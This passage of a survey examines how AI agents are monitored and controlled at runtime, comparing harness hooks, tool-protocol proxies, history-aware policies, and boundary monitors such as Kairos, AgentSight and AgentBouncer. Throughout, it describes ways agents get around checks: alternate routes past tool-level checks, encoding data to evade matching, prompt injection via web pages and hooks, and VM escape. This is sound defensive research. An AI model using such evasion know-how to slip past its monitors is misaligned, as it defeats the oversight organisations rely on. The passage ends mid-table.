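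There is little independent evidence. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake of AGT releases up to version 4.1.0, cites no production deployments. It reports that an outside red team, a group that tests a system by attacking it, examined AGT's code and published 15 ways around its enforcement, but judged the architecture sound on paper. These findings are a reason for caution about AGT, but they don't show whether ACS gives equivalent protection in different frameworks. Microsoft has published its own assessments, and describes one, *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), as an internal self-assessment and not a third-party audit.

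### A checkpoint in the tool protocol

Another way to reduce the number of adapters is to put the check in a protocol that several frameworks share. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool server sends the agent's client program a list of tools, with each tool's description and arguments. The model chooses a tool, the client sends a request, and the server runs the tool. Microsoft notes that the protocol has no built-in step for deciding whether a call is permitted.

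AGT can sit between the client and the tool servers as a proxy, a program that receives messages and passes them on. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, checks each call against the rules and inspects the server's response. Requests arrive in MCP's format whichever framework sent them, so one proxy can replace many framework adapters. The proxy can also run outside the agent's process, where the agent has less chance to alter it.

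However, the proxy receives the arguments of a call without the conversation that led to it, so it couldn't detect that an employee had typed the names on the restaurant guest list. It also receives no information about tools that the harness runs directly. MCP standardises the format of a tool's description, not the tool's meaning, so two servers can still use "share" for different operations.

Microsoft supports its argument for a separate check with an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. When safety instructions to the model were the only protection, the violation rate was 26.67 per cent. This result is evidence against relying on instructions alone, but it doesn't measure how well a proxy works across frameworks. *ToolGuardian* (2026) evaluates written rules for MCP tools more directly, on 16 tools and 20 scenarios. The paper describes its policy concepts as broader than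 MCP, but it leaves browser agents, code-running agents and cloud services for future work and says they may need additional facts and rules.

### Rules that need history

AGT's documentation describes a failure similar to the office example. AGT checks each tool call separately, so if its rules permit both reading a database and posting to Slack, an agent can read the customer list and post it in a public channel. Microsoft says it is developing rules for whole sequences of calls. Until those are ready, it suggests searching messages for patterns that indicate confidential data and limiting the number of tool calls.

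Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal account of such rules, which they call policies on paths. An agent's path is the sequence of steps it has completed, each with a type, an input and an output. A policy is a function

> π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path so far, *s\** is the step it proposes next, and Σ is a set of facts shared across the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the next step would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result.

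Ordinary access control typically uses only *A* and the type of *s\**, so it can't enforce the customer-list rule. Instructions in a prompt make some paths less likely but don't evaluate the next step, so they aren't a policy function.

One of the paper's examples covers data leaving the organisation. Each data source has a sensitivity level, and the policy engine records the highest level the agent has accessed. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the score is that level divided by the maximum. If the maximum is 10 and the customer list has level 8, a message scores 0 before the agent reads the list and 0.8 afterwards. But like Schneider's automaton, the policy doesn't distinguish between messages by content, so once the agent has read the list, a note about a moved meeting gets the same score as the list itself.

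The engine combines the scores of all its policies:

> *v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) ... (1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give a score of 0.1, the combined score is about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores could block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, which they usually aren't when policies react to the same database read. For now the scores express severity and aren't calibrated probabilities. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so it supports the argument that some rules need history but doesn't show how well its scoring would work.

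### Who keeps the history?

For the examples in Kaptein and colleagues' paper, a governance layer can store a few values instead of every step. These include the highest sensitivity level, whether a person has given approval and the number of steps so far. In their design, the policy engine stores these values and updates them after each step.

With ACS, the harness does that job. If the office agent reads the customer list, the verdict at `post_tool_call` can label the result "confidential". The harness has to store the label, track which later text comes from the list, and include the label in the snapshot when the agent tries to send that text. The rule then compares the label with the email tool's clearance.

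The comparison is easy to reuse in another framework, but each harness has to do the tracking. A harness might drop the label when it shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. The next snapshot would then lack the confidential label, and ACS would allow the message. This can happen without any tampering. A harness might also falsify its snapshots, but that is a separate problem.

Microsoft has good reasons for keeping ACS stateless. Any copy of the evaluator can handle any request, so it is easy to run many copies, and an auditor can repeat a decision from the stored inputs. An engine that keeps history must receive every relevant event from every framework, and all its copies must have the same record of those events.

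Kaptein and colleagues illustrate that difficulty with a product from Kyvvu, a company two of the three authors are affiliated with. Its engine works with LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and stores facts shared across the organisation. Updates to these facts take time to reach every copy, so the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once.

Shared history matters more when agents work together. Suppose an agent built with LangChain reads the customer list and passes a summary to an agent built with CrewAI, which emails it to an outsider. Each harness could accurately report its own agent's run, but neither report would include both the reading of the list and the email. Either the first harness has to pass the sensitivity label along with the summary, or both have to report to a common record. Kaptein and colleagues propose passing on at least the highest sensitivity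 level, but they consider it an unsolved problem, more broadly, what information should follow a delegated task.

### Rules that create duties

Some company rules require more than a yes-or-no decision. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a system whose rule language includes permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. Organisations can also state which rule takes priority when two conflict.

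In one example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment on its own. Approval from a named treasury authority overrides the prohibition, but the payment then creates a duty to file a report within 15 days. If the other party belongs to an exempt category, a dispensation removes that duty.

Joshi and colleagues argue that Rego and Cedar can't express obligations like this directly, though they note that a policy author can write a separate rule to check whether the required event has occurred. The difference is therefore partly convenience, because AgenticRei connects the duty to the permission and tracks its deadline, while a Rego author has to build that connection.

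A richer language doesn't give the monitor more control over the agent. As with Basin and colleagues' delivery deadline, the monitor can't stop the deadline from passing before the agent files the report. AgenticRei can record the obligation, remind the agent of it in the tool's result, and alert someone if the agent misses the deadline.

AgenticRei also lets an organisation write rules for categories of resources. For example, an organisation can declare that customer lists and supplier contacts are both personal data, then write one rule for personal data. The same rule will cover any new kind of record later added to that category. This could help with frameworks that use different names for similar things, but each framework still needs code to assign its resources to the right categories.

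That code, called an extractor, intercepts an action in the framework's middleware and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "payments agent, execute, high-value payment". The rule base doesn't store session histories, so for the customer-list rule the extractor would also have to supply the fact that the agent had read the list.

The evaluation measured the prototype's speed on a single machine. Each decision took under 10 milliseconds, and the query itself took less than one. The prototype simulates credential checks, and its integration with production agent software, including Microsoft's Agent Framework, is unfinished. The measurements suggest that a richer rule language need not slow an agent noticeably, but they don't show whether the same policy works in two frameworks.

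### The need for a cooperative harness

The case for standard hooks is strongest when a company controls its own harnesses and wants to prevent mistakes. It could then write one rule file instead of a separate version for each framework. Companies could also share adapters, so each wouldn't have to learn every framework's details itself. But Rubinlake notes that changing an AGT policy means editing a configuration file, running tests and deploying the result, so legal and compliance staff still depend on engineers.

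The objection is that every benefit depends on the harness calling the check and obeying it. ACS is fail-closed, meaning it denies an action if the check itself goes wrong. In Microsoft's tutorial, for example, ACS denies the action when the manifest is changed to look for the tool's name in the wrong place. But this protection begins only when the harness calls ACS. AGT's documentation describes a developer who installs the governance package but forgets to load any rules. The package then allows every action by default, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed".

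A separate policy engine can also become unavailable. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking actions when it doesn't respond in time, at least where regulation requires governance guarantees. The harness or another component in front of the tools has to enforce that block, because an unresponsive engine can't. If agents in different frameworks share one engine, its failure could stop them all.

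Deliberate evasion is harder to handle. Zou and colleagues point out that AGT's policy engine runs in the same process as the agent, so a compromised agent could change the policy's state, skip the check or call a tool directly. Code that an agent writes and runs may also act in ways that tool-level checks don't cover.

Some organisations can't install hooks because an outside supplier runs the agent and provides only logs. Kaptein and colleagues accept checking after the fact as a fallback in such cases.

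Network controls may still be available if the agent's traffic crosses a network that the organisation manages. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* describes a product that converts an ACS policy file into firewall rules. Aviatrix, which sells the firewall, claims an agent that ignores its own policy still can't reach an unauthorised tool. The firewall doesn't depend on the harness obeying a verdict, but a rule about where traffic may go is much coarser than one about what a message contains.

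## Can a monitor at the edge of the environment do without the agent's cooperation?

A firewall keeps working when a harness ignores its verdicts, but its rules are coarse. A monitor could apply finer rules with the same independence if it enclosed the agent's whole environment, so that every file change and network request had to pass through it. The monitor would then not depend on the harness to call it or act on its verdicts.

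### A check in one tool covers one route

The first argument for putting a monitor at the edge of the environment is coverage. Li and colleagues compared agents with operating systems and found 11 mechanisms intact, 65 missing, and 26 whose protection depended on the model following an instruction or on a check that another route bypasses. The last group worries the researchers most, because a system with such a check looks protected.

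Their thirteen experiments, which covered 25 of the mechanisms, showed that a check inside one tool doesn't stop an agent from achieving the same effect by another route. This weakness affected network connections as well as file changes. In some runs, a script issued the agent's tool calls in place of the model, so the results showed what the harness blocks regardless of what a model might choose. Real models sometimes took a second route after the first was blocked, even with no attacker involved.

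The totals are less certain than this finding. The verdicts for 84 of the 116 mechanisms are based on an analysis of documentation and design. The experiments used one model, ran without a person to approve actions, and covered particular versions of products that change often. But a rule fails if even one route around it is open, so the argument about coverage doesn't depend on exact totals.

Four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four work at the boundary between the agent and its host computer. They include virtualisation and sandboxing, so a monitor at that boundary can build on mature technology. But it can't fix problems inside the agent. Li and colleagues point out that a sandbox does nothing about weaknesses inside it, such as a log the agent writes about itself.

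*ActPlane* (2026) relies on the agent to declare rules but not to enforce them. Enforcement happens in the operating system's kernel, which an action reaches whichever tool or script started it, and slows execution by 1.9 to 8.4 per cent. The agent declares the rules because it has the context to work out which tests a rule like "run tests before committing" refers to. This arrangement suits rules that help the agent do its job. For the customer-list rule, the company would want to write the rule itself and give the agent no control over it.

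### An unmodified agent with three ways out

*Kairos* keeps both the rule and its enforcement outside the agent. The agent runs unmodified in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, and the monitor runs on the host computer. The design treats the agent's model, tools, memory and scripts as one sealed unit with three channels out.

The file channel gives the agent a working directory. The host keeps the original files read-only and stores every change in a separate layer on top of them. Programs inside the virtual machine get a combined view, so an edited file looks edited to the agent although the original is unchanged.

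The network channel is a proxy, and a firewall rule redirects all outgoing traffic to it. The virtual machine's disk image includes the proxy's certificate, so programs inside accept the proxy as the far end of an encrypted connection. The proxy can then read each request before passing it on, but only because the operator prepares the machine that the agent runs on.

The control channel is the agent's terminal, through which the employee sends a task and receives the agent's answer. The monitor can therefore compare the wording of the task with the agent's actions.

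Whatever crosses a channel becomes an event with five parts: the channel, the direction, the operation, the object (such as a file path or an address) and the content. When the office agent contacts a mail server, the event has the same form whether a messaging tool, a shell command or a script started it. The monitor therefore works with closed-source agents and still covers an agent after an update. The security code is also separate from the agent's code, so a company can audit or replace it without changing the agent, which Zou and colleagues say is not possible with AGT.

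### Holding an effect until it would become irreversible

A monitor that sees every effect still needs a way to decide which ones to allow. *Kairos* gives the example of an agent setting up a software project. The agent reads instructions on the web to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone records a new version of the project. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so a monitor that refused them all would break ordinary work. But nothing distinguishes a malicious hook from a legitimate one until it runs, so a monitor that allowed this one could leave a malicious hook in the project.

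The monitor therefore has a third option. For each proposed effect *e*, it chooses

> δ(trace so far, *e*) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}

A monitor defers an effect by holding it back while the agent continues as if it had happened. In the example, the monitor defers the write that installs the hook. The agent then records a new version, and the hook runs and tries to send a private key to an outsider. A rule blocks that request. The monitor also treats the attempt as evidence against the hook and discards the hook, so it never enters the original project. Ligatti and colleagues call this kind of monitor an edit automaton.

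The method of holding depends on where the effect would land.

| Effect | What the monitor does with a deferred one | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Keeps the change in the separate layer | The agent saves a draft report. |
| A request that changes something elsewhere | Stalls it at the proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply | The agent sends the note about the moved meeting. |
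| A request that fetches something | Gets a decision before it leaves, because the agent needs the real answer | The agent looks up a client's web page. |

Even a request that only fetches data can carry data out in its address. When it does, the monitor can't defer its decision until later evidence arrives.

The agent's actions after a deferral may build on the held change, so the monitor holds their effects too and decides on the whole group together. The prototype can keep only one such group open at a time, so it must decide on that group when another change needs holding. It must also decide on any open group when the task ends. After a refusal, the agent also receives notice that the rest of the user's request still stands.

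Older systems also held back output. *Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) describes a file system that lets programs run ahead of a slow disk but withholds their output from the outside world until the data it depends on is safely stored. To an outside observer, the computer behaves as if it had waited for the disk each time, and the programs need no changes.

Other designs hold effects inside the agent's own software. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) stages a task's external effects in the agent runtime and checks the whole sequence before releasing them. *Atomix* (2026) does something similar at the tool interface, using an adapter for each tool to record what a call reads and what it may change. In a test of messages that can't be recalled, it released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. So holding can be very reliable for effects that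 go through the tool interface. If a script produces an effect without using that interface, *Atomix* doesn't hold it, whereas under *Kairos* the effect still has to cross a channel.

### How the monitor chooses

The operator writes a short policy file that names trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. For each effect, the monitor then works through three questions:

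1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect come from a trusted source? These include the recipient of a message or the command that a program will run. The body of a message can contain untrusted text, as a summary of an incoming email must.
3. May the destination receive the data that the effect carries?

The monitor releases the effect if no rule forbids it and the answers to the second and third questions are both yes. Otherwise, the monitor defers.

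Suppose the policy treats the employee's request as trusted. If the request gives the client's address, the note about the moved meeting passes. If the agent found the address in an incoming email instead, the note fails the second question and the monitor defers it. If the agent has read the customer list and puts names from it into the note, the note fails the third question and the monitor also defers it. A company that wants the monitor to refuse the note has to write an explicit rule.

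The monitor works from what crosses the channels because it can't follow a name through the model's calculations. It keeps one set of values the agent has received from trusted sources and another of sensitive values the agent has read. A recipient counts as trusted only if it equals a trusted value once the monitor has converted both to lower case and removed spaces. An effect counts as containing sensitive data if any part of it matches a sensitive value. If the monitor fails to recognise a trusted address, it defers a message needlessly, but if it fails to recognise a customer's name, the name may get out.

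This procedure can handle the restaurant guest list, which a monitor at the network's edge couldn't. If the agent opened the customer list earlier in the session, the twelve names match sensitive values the agent has read, and the monitor defers the message. If the agent hasn't opened the list, the names don't match and don't cause a deferral.

A deferred effect goes to what the paper calls a decision oracle. This can be a person or another policy engine, but by default it is a second language model, which has no tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the held effects, the trace, and the outside content the effects build on. In the guest list example, the task would show that the employee had supplied the names. The input describes in words where each value came from, for example a particular file rather than the user's message, because a language model tends to read a bare label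 such as "untrusted" as a verdict.

The oracle can release only what the rules deferred. It can't override a refusal, and the monitor treats a failed or unreadable answer as a refusal. But the oracle reads outside content, which an attacker can use to try to influence its answer. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about the model-based permission checks in current coding agents, whose input includes text that the agent controls.

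### Confinement and authorisation

The design separates two properties. Confinement means that the agent's effects leave only through the monitor and only after the monitor releases them. Authorisation means that the monitor releases the right ones. *Kairos* guarantees the first, in three parts:

1. Every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
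3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable from outside.

These hold even if the agent is entirely hostile and no matter how the monitor makes its decisions, so they don't show that the decisions are good. A monitor that released everything, including the customer list, would satisfy all three.

The guarantees assume that no other channels exist and that the host computer and the monitor are trustworthy and work correctly. The design does not address escapes from the virtual machine or covert channels (ways of signalling through something that isn't meant to carry data, such as the timing of permitted requests).

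The third concerns the company that provides the model. An agent that uses a commercial model sends its context to the provider's servers at every step. The monitor decrypts and logs this traffic but always lets it through, on the assumption that the provider isn't working with the attacker. When the office agent reads the customer list into its context, the list therefore goes to the provider. The rule that the list must not leave the company holds only if the provider counts as part of the company. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the need for this assumption, but many companies want models that they can't run themselves.

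Authorisation has weaker support. The matching procedure assumes that an agent under an attacker's influence will follow the attacker's instructions but won't disguise the data it sends. If the agent encodes the customers' names before sending them, the procedure no longer matches them. The monitor still holds any message it defers, but it may not defer this one. Authorisation therefore depends on the agent not hiding where its data came from, whereas confinement needs no cooperation from the agent. The designers accept that they can only measure how well authorisation works.

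### What the benchmark scores measure

Their measurements concern indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. They used three benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, set in simulated applications for banking, chat, travel and office work.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) objected in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of those 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan. Their own benchmark has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and includes helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in, so a defence that discards all outside instructions fails.

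The third benchmark, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces fixed attack texts with an attacker that uses a language model to rewrite them over six rounds. The attacker observes only whether each version succeeds. One detection filter had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent of the rewritten attacks got past it.

Each cell below gives the percentage without a defence and then with *Kairos*.

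| Benchmark and agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0 → 2.7 | 82.7 → 85.1 | 59.8 → 69.5 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8 → 1.7 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 55.5 → 37.1 |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 → 8.8 | 66.7 → 65.3 | Not reported |

These benchmarks have no boundary for the monitor to guard, because their tools are simulated objects in a program's memory, with no virtual machine, file system or network underneath. The designers therefore wrote an adapter that stands in for the boundary. When the agent calls a simulated tool, the adapter reports the call to the monitor as an outgoing event and the result as an incoming one. For each tool, the policy also declares whether an action is reversible and which argument names its destination. The monitor thus received tool names and labelled arguments,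 which a deployed monitor at the edge wouldn't have. In the earlier notation, the scores measure *g*, the decision procedure, combined with an *h* written for these particular tools. They don't measure whether an agent can get around the real boundary, or how well the procedure works on raw file operations and requests.

In the paper's speed tests of the real boundary, creating, writing, saving, reading and deleting a small file took 9.62 milliseconds longer in total, or about 1.9 milliseconds per operation, and the proxy added about 1.15 milliseconds to a request. Both delays are much shorter than the time a model takes to choose its next action. Consulting the oracle adds more overhead, raising the amount of text that the models processed by 17.7 per cent in ordinary AgentDojo runs and 33.6 per cent under attack.

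The results are encouraging as a test of the decision procedure. On AgentDojo, the rules alone released 83 per cent of effects in runs without an attack, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of the rest. The rise in completed tasks from 82.7 to 85.1 per cent is a difference of a handful of tasks in a single run and probably isn't a real improvement. The gain under attack is larger, likely because an undefended agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons its user's task, whereas the refusal notice directs a defended agent back to it.

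The designers also tried a strict setting that refuses everything the rules would have deferred. Attack success changed no more than they would expect between runs, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present. So the rules supplied nearly all the security, while deferral and the oracle let the agent complete more tasks. The attacks were relatively easy for the rules to stop because a planted instruction usually introduces a new recipient or web address, which the question about trusted sources is designed to catch. None of the three benchmarks includes an attack made up entirely of individually legitimate steps, such as reading the customer list and writing to a client.

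Holding effects lowered the success rate on the open-ended AgentDyn tasks. Under attack, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. Releasing one effect doesn't clear the value that caused the hold, so an address from an untrusted page can trigger a new hold each time the agent uses it. An office agent that spends a day corresponding with a new client could face repeated holds.

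The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. The oracle then treats the document's instructions as the user's own. Ma and colleagues found that requests that leave the choice of action to outside content are also riskier than more specific ones when there is no defence. On GPT-4o-mini, 87.5 per cent of the fixed attacks on such requests succeeded, against 63.9 and 43.3 per cent in the two more specific groups. The true risk is probably higher than the measured 8.8 per cent, because the threat model allows an attacker who knows the policy and the oracle, while the attacker in the test knew neither.

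Progent, a defence that limits an agent's tool calls, did slightly better than *Kairos* on AutoDojo, with 7.7 per cent of attacks succeeding. The paper ranks defences by a combined score:

> score = tasks completed without an attack × (1 − attack success)

On AgentDojo, this formula gives 82.8 for *Kairos*, 69.2 for Progent and 37.9 for CaMeL. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, let through only 0.2 per cent of attacks but completed 38.0 per cent of tasks. The formula gives equal weight to blocking attacks and completing tasks, so a company that can't tolerate a single leak might still prefer CaMeL. On AgentDyn, a method that simply repeats the user's request after each tool result has the second-best score, even though it let through 31.2 per cent of attacks.

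The designers ran each test configuration only once, so small differences between scores mean little. They also used fairly old models, partly to match the published figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo, which they reused instead of running those defences again. This limits what the tests can show about current agents. Li, Wen and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the standard attack text, and Ma and colleagues found that it succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time. The fall from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent couldn't have occurred with a model like that, because the defence would have had almost nothing to reduce. Stronger attacks on current models would be a better test.

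### Dependence on the isolation layer

The company no longer has to trust the harness to report events or obey verdicts. The guarantees don't depend on why an agent misbehaves, so they would cover a planted instruction, a poisoned tool, a misaligned model or an ordinary mistake. *Kairos* cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that agents can compromise systems far outside their task.

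In exchange, the company has to trust the isolation layer. It must run the agent in a virtual machine that it controls, send all traffic through the proxy, and block every other route out of the machine. If an administrator later connects a shared folder directly to the virtual machine, the agent can change files there without going through the monitor, and the first guarantee fails even though the monitor's code is unchanged. An agent capable enough to break out of the virtual machine would defeat all three guarantees. The benchmarks provide no evidence about how likely that is.

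A monitor at the edge also has less context than one in the harness. A rule written for tools can refer to an operation and the role of each argument, while a rule at the boundary can refer only to a path or destination and the values in transit. Rules that need more information must go to the oracle. The designers therefore regard checks at the tool interface as a complement to their own. A company could run ACS in its harness, where the context is richest, to catch most violations, and use the boundary monitor to catch those the harness misses.

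## How can the monitor tell what a low-level event means?

A monitor at the boundary can hold every file change and request, but it must still recognise the ones that matter. The company's rule concerns customers and messages, while a monitor of system calls receives file paths, process numbers and strings of bytes. Computer scientists use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between such events and what they mean for the task or the rule. They encountered it in the early 2000s, when they began to move security software out of the operating system.

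### Reading a computer from outside

A virtual machine monitor is a program that runs a virtual machine and gives the operating system inside, called the guest, what looks like a complete computer. The monitor is much smaller and simpler than an operating system, which makes it a good place for security software. An intruder who takes over the guest can't switch off a check that runs outside it. One check can also serve guests from several vendors if it relies only on the virtual hardware.

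*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes a tradeoff in where to put an intrusion detector. A detector on the computer it protects has an excellent view of the software there, but an attacker can easily reach it. A detector in the network is harder to attack but easier to evade, because it has a poor view of what happens inside the computer. Garfinkel and Rosenblum instead used virtual machine introspection, which puts the detector in the virtual machine monitor, where it can inspect the guest's state and mediate everything between the guest's software and the hardware. Their prototype, Livewire, detected real attacks with a few simple policies.

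At that level, though, the monitor has access only to memory pages and disk blocks, not to files or users. Suppose it has to identify which program changed the customer list. A disk write gives it a block number and some bytes. To connect the block to a file, the monitor needs a description of how the guest's file system arranges data. To find the program, it needs the location of the guest's list of running programs and the meaning of each field in that list. Developers therefore have to rebuild part of the guest operating system inside the monitor.

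Some services don't have to interpret events at all, such as one that logs every input to the virtual machine for later replay. Many operating systems also share network protocols and file-system formats, so a monitor can interpret those the same way on each system. The other information needed to interpret events is specific to one operating system, and often to one version of it. A monitor that relies on this information is less independent of the guest.

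### Does the monitor still trust the guest?

Moving a monitor outside the guest protects the monitor's code, but the guest still produces the data that the monitor reads. If an intruder controls the guest's kernel, the list of running programs may be incomplete, or its fields may no longer mean what the monitor's developers expected, so the monitor draws a false conclusion even though its own code works correctly. Researchers have evaded introspection tools by breaking the assumptions about the guest kernel that were built into those tools. A monitor outside the guest still depends on the guest to arrange its data in the expected way, unless it can get the same information elsewhere.

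A monitor can get some of this meaning from the hardware. Before a program can run, the processor's registers must identify the region of memory it may use, so a monitor that tracks those registers can detect a program missing from the guest's list of programs. But the hardware has no record of anything as specific as a customer list.

The problem is easier for AI agents in one respect, because a monitor can observe system calls to a kernel that the agent doesn't control. That kernel determines what "open this file" means, and the agent can't change the meaning unless it first takes over the kernel. The monitor must still infer how system calls relate to the task, such as whether an upload at ten o'clock has anything to do with the customer list that the agent opened at nine.

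### Linking system events to the model's replies

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of the missing context from the agent's conversation with its model. The harness sends that conversation over an encrypted connection, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library's functions that handle text before encryption and after decryption. It can then read prompts and replies without any change to the harness. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. Both kinds use eBPF, a Linux facility that checks small programs for safety and then runs them inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

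AgentSight then looks for three signs that a reply from the model led to an event:

- **Descent.** The agent, or a process that the agent started, caused the event.
- **Timing.** The event came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text.** A file name, address or command from the reply appears again in the system call.

A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's stated goal. For the restaurant guest list, the intercepted conversation would include the employee's request with the twelve names, so the second model could trace the names to that request even if the harness reported nothing. But AgentSight can read the conversation only if the harness uses an encryption library that AgentSight's probes cover, so this check still depends on how the agent's software is built.

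In tests with the coding agent Claude Code, AgentSight slowed three tasks by 0.4, 3.4 and 4.9 per cent, or 2.9 per cent on average, with three runs of each task. The evidence that it interprets events correctly comes from three case studies, which don't establish an error rate. In the first, AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model detected that the agent was following a planted instruction. In the other two, it found an agent that kept repeating a failing call, and delays among six agents working together. AgentSight only observes, so it can't stop a message that the second model classifies as a leak.

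### Following data through files

Descent and timing both fail when data sit in a file for a while. Suppose the office agent saves customers' names in a temporary file, and a backup program copies that file to another server at night. The agent didn't start the backup program, and the model sent no recent reply that would explain the copy.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track this kind of connection inside the kernel by marking the agent's process and passing the mark along under four rules:

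1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
2. When a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark.
3. When any process reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it receives the mark.

The kernel attaches a file's mark to its internal record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it. Cui and colleagues write the update as

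> τ′ = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

where τ holds a 1 for every marked process or file and a 0 for every other, and C is a table with a single 1 that shows the direction of influence in the latest event. The product finds what the event newly marks, and the "or" keeps every earlier mark.

In their test, a script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read it tens of seconds after the agent had finished. Langfuse, a tool that records an agent's steps from inside its software, could not trace the chain of events past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. The researchers designed the chain themselves, so the test shows that the four rules work as specified, but not how often they mislead in ordinary use. Agent-Warden increased the running time of a workload of rapid process and file operations by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent.

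The mark means only that something is connected to the agent, so a file of customers' names and a lunch menu can carry the same mark. The fourth rule marks a parent process even if it never used its child's output, so marks can spread further than the data did. In other cases they don't spread far enough, because Agent-Warden doesn't follow network traffic, pipes between programs or files that a program maps directly into memory. Restarting the computer erases the marks. Like AgentSight, the prototype can't yet block anything.

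### Asking a model to judge each system call

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to interpret an event before it takes effect. When a tool makes a system call that could matter, the kernel pauses the call and AgentBouncer reduces it to an access request: an operation, a resource and whether the access reads or writes. A proxy puts network requests into the same form. The language model, called the arbiter, receives the access request along with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it.

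The arbiter assesses whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It denies unsafe requests however necessary they appear, and allows requests that are both safe and clearly necessary. The less necessary a request seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. The same system call can therefore get different verdicts depending on the task. For example, an agent may add a line to the user's shell configuration file if the user asked it to change those settings, but not if the user asked it to edit documentation.

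Asking a model about every call would be too slow. A typical task in the tests produced 28,167 decisions, which Joos and Pradel estimate would have taken the arbiter 25.5 hours and cost about 13 dollars. Sixty preset rules, such as one that lets programs load shared libraries, settled 96.69 per cent of them. Stored answers settled nearly all the rest, leaving the arbiter an average of 7.8 decisions per task. AgentBouncer raised the average time for a task from 60 to 108 seconds and added about a third of a cent in model costs.

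The evaluation combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent, making 340 attacks, while the agent worked on real programming problems. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41 per cent to 10.59 per cent. When there was no attack, the agent solved about as many problems with AgentBouncer (72.94 per cent) as without it (71.47 per cent). The arbiter or the rules wrongly denied something in 3.42 per cent of harmless tool calls, but most programs handled the refusal, and only 0.25 per cent of the calls failed.

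Two comparisons show why it matters where the check happens. A filter that judged tool calls before they ran let through 11.47 per cent of attacks, close to AgentBouncer's figure, but it refused so many harmless calls that the agent solved only 1.18 per cent of the problems. AgentSentinel judged events inside the computer after they had happened and then killed the responsible process, and 33.82 per cent of attacks succeeded against it. In some of those cases, it reached the correct verdict too late to stop the attack.

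Joos and Pradel also removed the arbiter and denied everything the preset rules didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24 per cent of the problems. The arbiter therefore helped by recognising legitimate work, much as the oracle did in *Kairos*.

Most of the successful attacks consisted of a step that wasn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a file without sending it anywhere. In other cases the arbiter lacked information, because its input includes which file a program is trying to change but not what the program will write.

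AgentBouncer also depends partly on the harness to interpret system calls. It controls the calls whatever the harness does, but it relies on the harness to identify which task and tool call each one belongs to, and Joos and Pradel assume that an attacker hasn't modified the harness. The agent's stated reason is less reliable, because planted text can influence it. Attacks that put text into the task description succeeded 14.12 per cent of the time, compared with 7.06 per cent for the other attacks, although most of the successes again involved steps that weren't clearly harmful.

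### Translating system calls into abstract actions

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) replaces the model's judgment with a fixed translation and a record of where sensitive data have gone. Like *Kairos*, it keeps file changes in a separate layer and holds network requests at a proxy until it reaches a verdict. It traces each command's system calls, translates the trace into a sequence of abstract actions and checks them against a policy.

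Every file and network address has an information-flow label that shows how sensitive its contents are. In the test policy, the confidentiality labels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, in rising order. The agent's context (the text the model has received) also has a label. Each of the eleven abstract actions has a defined effect on the labels.

| Abstract actions | Effect |
|---|---|
| Read a file, receive from the network | The context takes the higher of its own label and the source's. |
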